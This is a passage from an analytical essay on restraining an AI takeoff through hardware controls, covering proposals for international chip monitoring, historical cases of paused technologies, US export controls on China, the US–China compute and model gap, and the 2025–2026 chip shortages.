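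The plan that Barnett wants governments to keep available builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries would forbid the largest training runs and move all clusters above a certain size into data centers where inspectors and monitoring devices could check how the chips were being used. Factories could send new chips only to those data centers. Governments would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes it easier to train a model across scattered chips. Each country would let its rivals verify its compliance.

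People could keep using today's models, since Barnett doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. This makes the plan much less disruptive than switching the chips off. But if countries couldn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and invite inspectors to confirm that they had no power.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme that would put more of the controls into the hardware. Chips would have built-in limits on the work they can do, and some would need a renewable license to keep running. An international registry would track each chip from factory to user. The scheme would also allow quotas on chip production.

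These plans focus on training because, according to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, has proposed controls on hardware with about the computing power of 16 H100s or more. A model that needs only eight chips could run below that limit, so the plan has to prevent dangerous models from being built.

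Deleting such a model wouldn't solve the problem. The largest models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many copies during ordinary training and spread them across thousands of chips. Even an honest company couldn't prove to a foreign government that every copy was gone.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose control and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Five are "almost impossible" to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, the arrival of much more efficient kinds of AI, and the development, public release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. Losing track of chips is only "difficult" to reverse, and a refusal to accept inspectors is reversible. These ratings are Barnett's judgments, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because a government can search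 for lost chips but nobody can erase widespread knowledge of an algorithm.

A hardware freeze doesn't directly prevent any of those five losses, since algorithms would keep improving. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a training run that needs 116,000 chips today would need only about 1,000 a little over four years from now. At the fast end, that drop would take 14 months. A freeze can restrain a long takeoff only if algorithms improve at roughly the slower rate, or if governments restrict research as well. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

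According to Barnett, nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is, so governments should prepare before they are sure they want to restrain AI. They could find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent compute from large data centers instead of owning chips. These measures wouldn't stop AI development and would cost much less than a freeze. The case for them doesn't depend much on whether takeoff will be fast or slow, since a government would need the same records to enforce a limit either way.

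Some of the tools will take years to develop and deploy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to monitor or control chips and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. One is a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts the chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had it. If work began now, such meters would become widespread sometime between 2032 and the end of 2034.

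Until then, inspectors would have to rely on electricity use, cloud companies' records and visits to data centers. Software that analyzes signals such as power use and network traffic has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the owners weren't trying to hide it. If takeoff happens in the next few years, monitoring would have to work with chips not designed for it.

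## What past technologies, export controls and shortages show

No government has halted the world's supply of AI chips, so the historical evidence is indirect. It comes from technologies that stopped advancing for years and then started again, from US controls on chip sales to China, and from recent shortages, which have limited chip production without any law.

### Technologies that paused and started again

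The fear that a pause would end in a sudden jump assumes that developers would catch up quickly afterwards. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, for a steady trend followed by a pause and then a rapid return to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something external, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He found no good example of a technology catching up in this way.

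Land speed records came closest. They rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and made little progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose sharply for two years, not quite back to the old trend, and stalled again. The most important input had improved while the record stood still, because engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war. But private buyers couldn't easily get a jet engine until after 1958, and no jet car broke the record for another five years. Heninger suspects somebody would have built one sooner if the record had mattered more. Even the most expensive record cars cost only tens of millions of dollars.

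The graph of optical cable capacity looks most like an overhang, because growth paused and then capacity returned to its trend. But the pause came from the technology itself. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, while the delayed generation needed three that had to work together. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it. Neither case resembles a government-imposed pause.

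Heninger also looked at bans. To see whether alcohol producers returned from Prohibition (1920 to 1933) with much better industrial methods, he looked for figures on their costs but found none. Americans drank less just after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. In nuclear power, safety regulation reversed a rapid fall in construction costs during the 1960s. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut costs tenfold, back to their earlier level. Nobody expects the fall of about a millionfold needed to catch up fully with the old trend.

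Very few of Heninger's several hundred graphs can test the overhang argument, because a test needs an external pause during which the main input keeps improving. Heninger doesn't report how many had such a pause, and he describes only a few. If there were five such cases and one of them partly caught up, we would know very little about how common catching up is.

Another objection, from a commenter on the AI Impacts blog, is that AI progress may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. Progress in many other technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so nothing useful builds up when that research stops. Heninger's essay partly answers the objection. Record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, but AI is a major market for the chips it uses, so a pause would slow chip progress too. The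 objection applies only to a pause that leaves chip production alone.

Heninger also doubts that a ban's restrictions would all end at once. Legislators find it easier to pass rules than to repeal them, and the coalition that won a temporary ban will usually fight to extend it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences imposed a temporary ban on experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A conference the next year replaced it with strict guidelines, and the field is still more tightly regulated than it was before the ban. If AI restrictions ended this way, developers couldn't use the backlog of chips all at once.

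A reader of the essay suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited how many battleships the great powers could build and how large they could be. It is a better parallel than most for a limit on AI hardware, since rival governments agreed to it and it lasted until 1936. The United States worked around it by getting better performance out of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, and Italy misstated the weight of its ships. Japan eventually left. The US Navy entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and built 27 more by 1945, which the reader took for an overhang. Using tonnage data with errors as large as tenfold, Heninger found signs of a surge in the American fleet and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the others. A writer on naval history replied that the United States built those carriers because it was at war, and would have done so in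 any war with Japan. The treaty is better evidence that rivals can keep a limit on hardware for over a decade, with some cheating, than it is of what happens once the limit ends.

### The controls on chips for China

US export controls are the closest thing to a test of a hardware restriction on AI. CNAS (2025) dates the first controls on chipmaking equipment for China to 2019. Controls on AI chips followed in 2022, and the government tightened them in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of compute to most other countries, but the next administration withdrew that rule.

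The controls have been leaky and changeable. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, much as American shipbuilders had done under the naval treaty. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* describes how the Trump administration then blocked the H20 as well. Sales of Nvidia chips to China later resumed. According to SemiAnalysis, the US commerce secretary said this was necessary to get China to restart shipments of materials that American industry needs. A chip limit may therefore not last through a slow takeoff. Heninger may be right that most regulations are hard to repeal, but a country that is short of chips can have something to trade for them.

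Still, China has far less compute than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines Huawei's chip sales with the amount of power the buildings could use, which Cottier and Bye worked out from the cooling units visible in satellite images. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much compute as the Huawei site. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, or 18 times as much.

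The gap between the largest sites will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues, Horinger will have about 2 percent of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

China has plenty of electricity for data centers, but Huawei can't make enough good chips to fill them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much compute out of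 each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 100 to one. Seven years after the first equipment controls, Huawei still makes its processors with an older generation of manufacturing technology. Controls on chipmaking tools can hold a country back for a long time, and their effect on output seems to be growing.

### How far behind Chinese models are

China lags the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Epoch AI found, using its Capabilities Index, that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

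More recent comparisons disagree, mostly because they measure different things. Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models (Caixin Global, 2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, it did much worse in a British and American study of cyberattack ability, scoring 32.2 percent while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, as reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

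By October a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model, according to a Korean news report, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. For a government worried about dangerous abilities, the cyberattack result probably matters more than the general rankings. But none of these figures shows Chinese AI falling behind as fast as the gap in chips would suggest.

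Chinese companies have built capable models with few chips. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a sixth of what GPT-4 took, and its March 2025 version scored 11 points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4 had two years earlier. Better algorithms could explain this. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company can match a two-year-old model with a ninth of the compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is a stronger example because it came out only three months after GPT-5, and it scored 145 to GPT-5's 150. It used perhaps a sixteenth of the training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

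Some of the savings come from new designs. Kyle Chan described several in testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026. Models can use only a subset of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek found a version of attention, the step in which a model relates each part of a text to the others, that needs less computing, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, adopted it. Moonshot developed its own less demanding version, which can handle a million tokens at once. A shortage of chips gives companies a strong reason to look for such methods, and once they publish them, companies with plenty of chips can use them too.

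Inferior chips have also slowed Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis reported that training on Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still generated most of the output DeepSeek's users received at the time.

### Why the lag doesn't measure the effect of chips

A rough calculation shows how much of a lag the chip gap alone would produce. Parrack's estimate gives the United States about nine times as much AI compute as China. The world's computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 9.9-fold. If both countries had the same algorithms and divided their chips in the same way, the lag would be:

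log 9 / log 9.9 = 0.96 years, or about 11.5 months

Under this formula, the average lag of seven months corresponds to a compute gap of just under four to one, so Chinese companies have performed as if they had more than twice the compute they really had. The estimate is crude because the compute of the best company in each country matters most, but something other than chips seems to have kept the lag short.

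Companies that are behind probably get much of their help from the leaders. A company that starts later knows which methods worked and doesn't have to pay for the failed experiments. It can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists distillation and talent as possible ways for companies with little compute to compete. It notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese companies could fall further behind. If they did, it would be hard to tell how much was due to the crackdown and how much to export controls.

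Smuggling also weakened the controls. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies would then have had about 50% more compute than without smuggling, which corresponds to about two months in the formula above. China's own chips weakened the controls too. By March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, each about three quarters as fast as an H100.

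The controls created at most part of the gap in compute. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they might have bought far fewer chips than US firms even without the controls. Epoch AI's record of the lag starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it can't be used to compare the lag before and after.

Loosening the controls would be informative but risky. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these exports would more than double the stock China had at the end of 2025. If Chinese models then caught up within months, that would mean a lack of chips had been the main problem, and a backlog of chips after a pause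 would look more dangerous. If they stayed seven months behind, learning by doing would matter more.

### The shortages of 2025 and 2026

A shortage limits new hardware without inspectors, and it affects every country. According to CNAS (2026), the chip shortage of 2026 arose partly because demand had exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that factories could make enough processors in 2025, but high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, were bottlenecks. Chips also need data centers to run in, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes limits on grid capacity, permits and political support as tightening in the United States.

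The shortages may have slowed the growth of compute a little. The world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured, compared with an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At the average rate, the stock would have been about 27 percent larger at the end of that year. The shortages may not explain all of this difference, since tripling usually gets harder as an industry grows.

The shortage seems to have barely slowed the leading companies. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had nearly 15 times as many 27 months later, a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's forecast of its own data center capacity implies growth of perhaps 2.5-fold a year through 2027, only slightly slower than its earlier threefold growth. CNAS worries instead that rising chip prices could shut out scientists and other researchers. A halt to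 chip production would probably also start with the largest companies taking chips from everyone else.

Capability growth has not visibly slowed either. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The best score rose by about 1.5 points a month before GPT-5 and by slightly more after it. This is only weak evidence that chips don't matter, because the limit on compute was mild. Compute was still more than doubling every year, and developers trained the models of late 2026 partly on chips delivered before the shortage became severe. AI systems were also doing more of the research by then, which could have hidden a slowdown.

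Even a lasting shortage of this size would delay a takeoff only slightly. In the constant-rate example used earlier, with algorithms improving threefold a year, cutting compute growth from 3.3-fold to 2.6-fold a year throughout a five-year takeoff would lengthen it by about seven months. The same cut would add about three days to a three-month takeoff in which algorithms improve a thousandfold a year.

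### Applying these cases to a takeoff

For a slow takeoff, the most useful lesson from the export controls is that a restriction can last and its effects can build up. The controls have survived for years under governments of both parties, despite smuggling and reversals. So far, Chinese companies have made up for much of the gap by learning from American ones. Huawei's output may fall to a hundredth of Nvidia's. If China's whole stock of compute eventually fell to a hundredth of America's, the same formula would give a lag of two years instead of one. The takeoff would have to last many years for that to happen, because China's old and smuggled chips would first have to become a small part of its stock.

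Under export controls, a Chinese company can still copy methods that an American company found by running huge experiments on a growing supply of chips. A worldwide freeze would stop every country's supply from growing, so nobody could run larger experiments and there would be less to copy. The seven-month lag could therefore greatly understate how much a freeze would slow AI.

None of these cases includes a fast takeoff, because people still did most of the research. Chinese companies have had months to study each American advance before the next one arrived. If takeoff lasted only three months, the leader's would end four months before a country seven months behind began its own. Export controls could then determine who gets superintelligence first, even though they would not slow the leader. If takeoff lasted five years, the second country would begin seven months after the leader, and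 their takeoffs would overlap for the next four years and five months.
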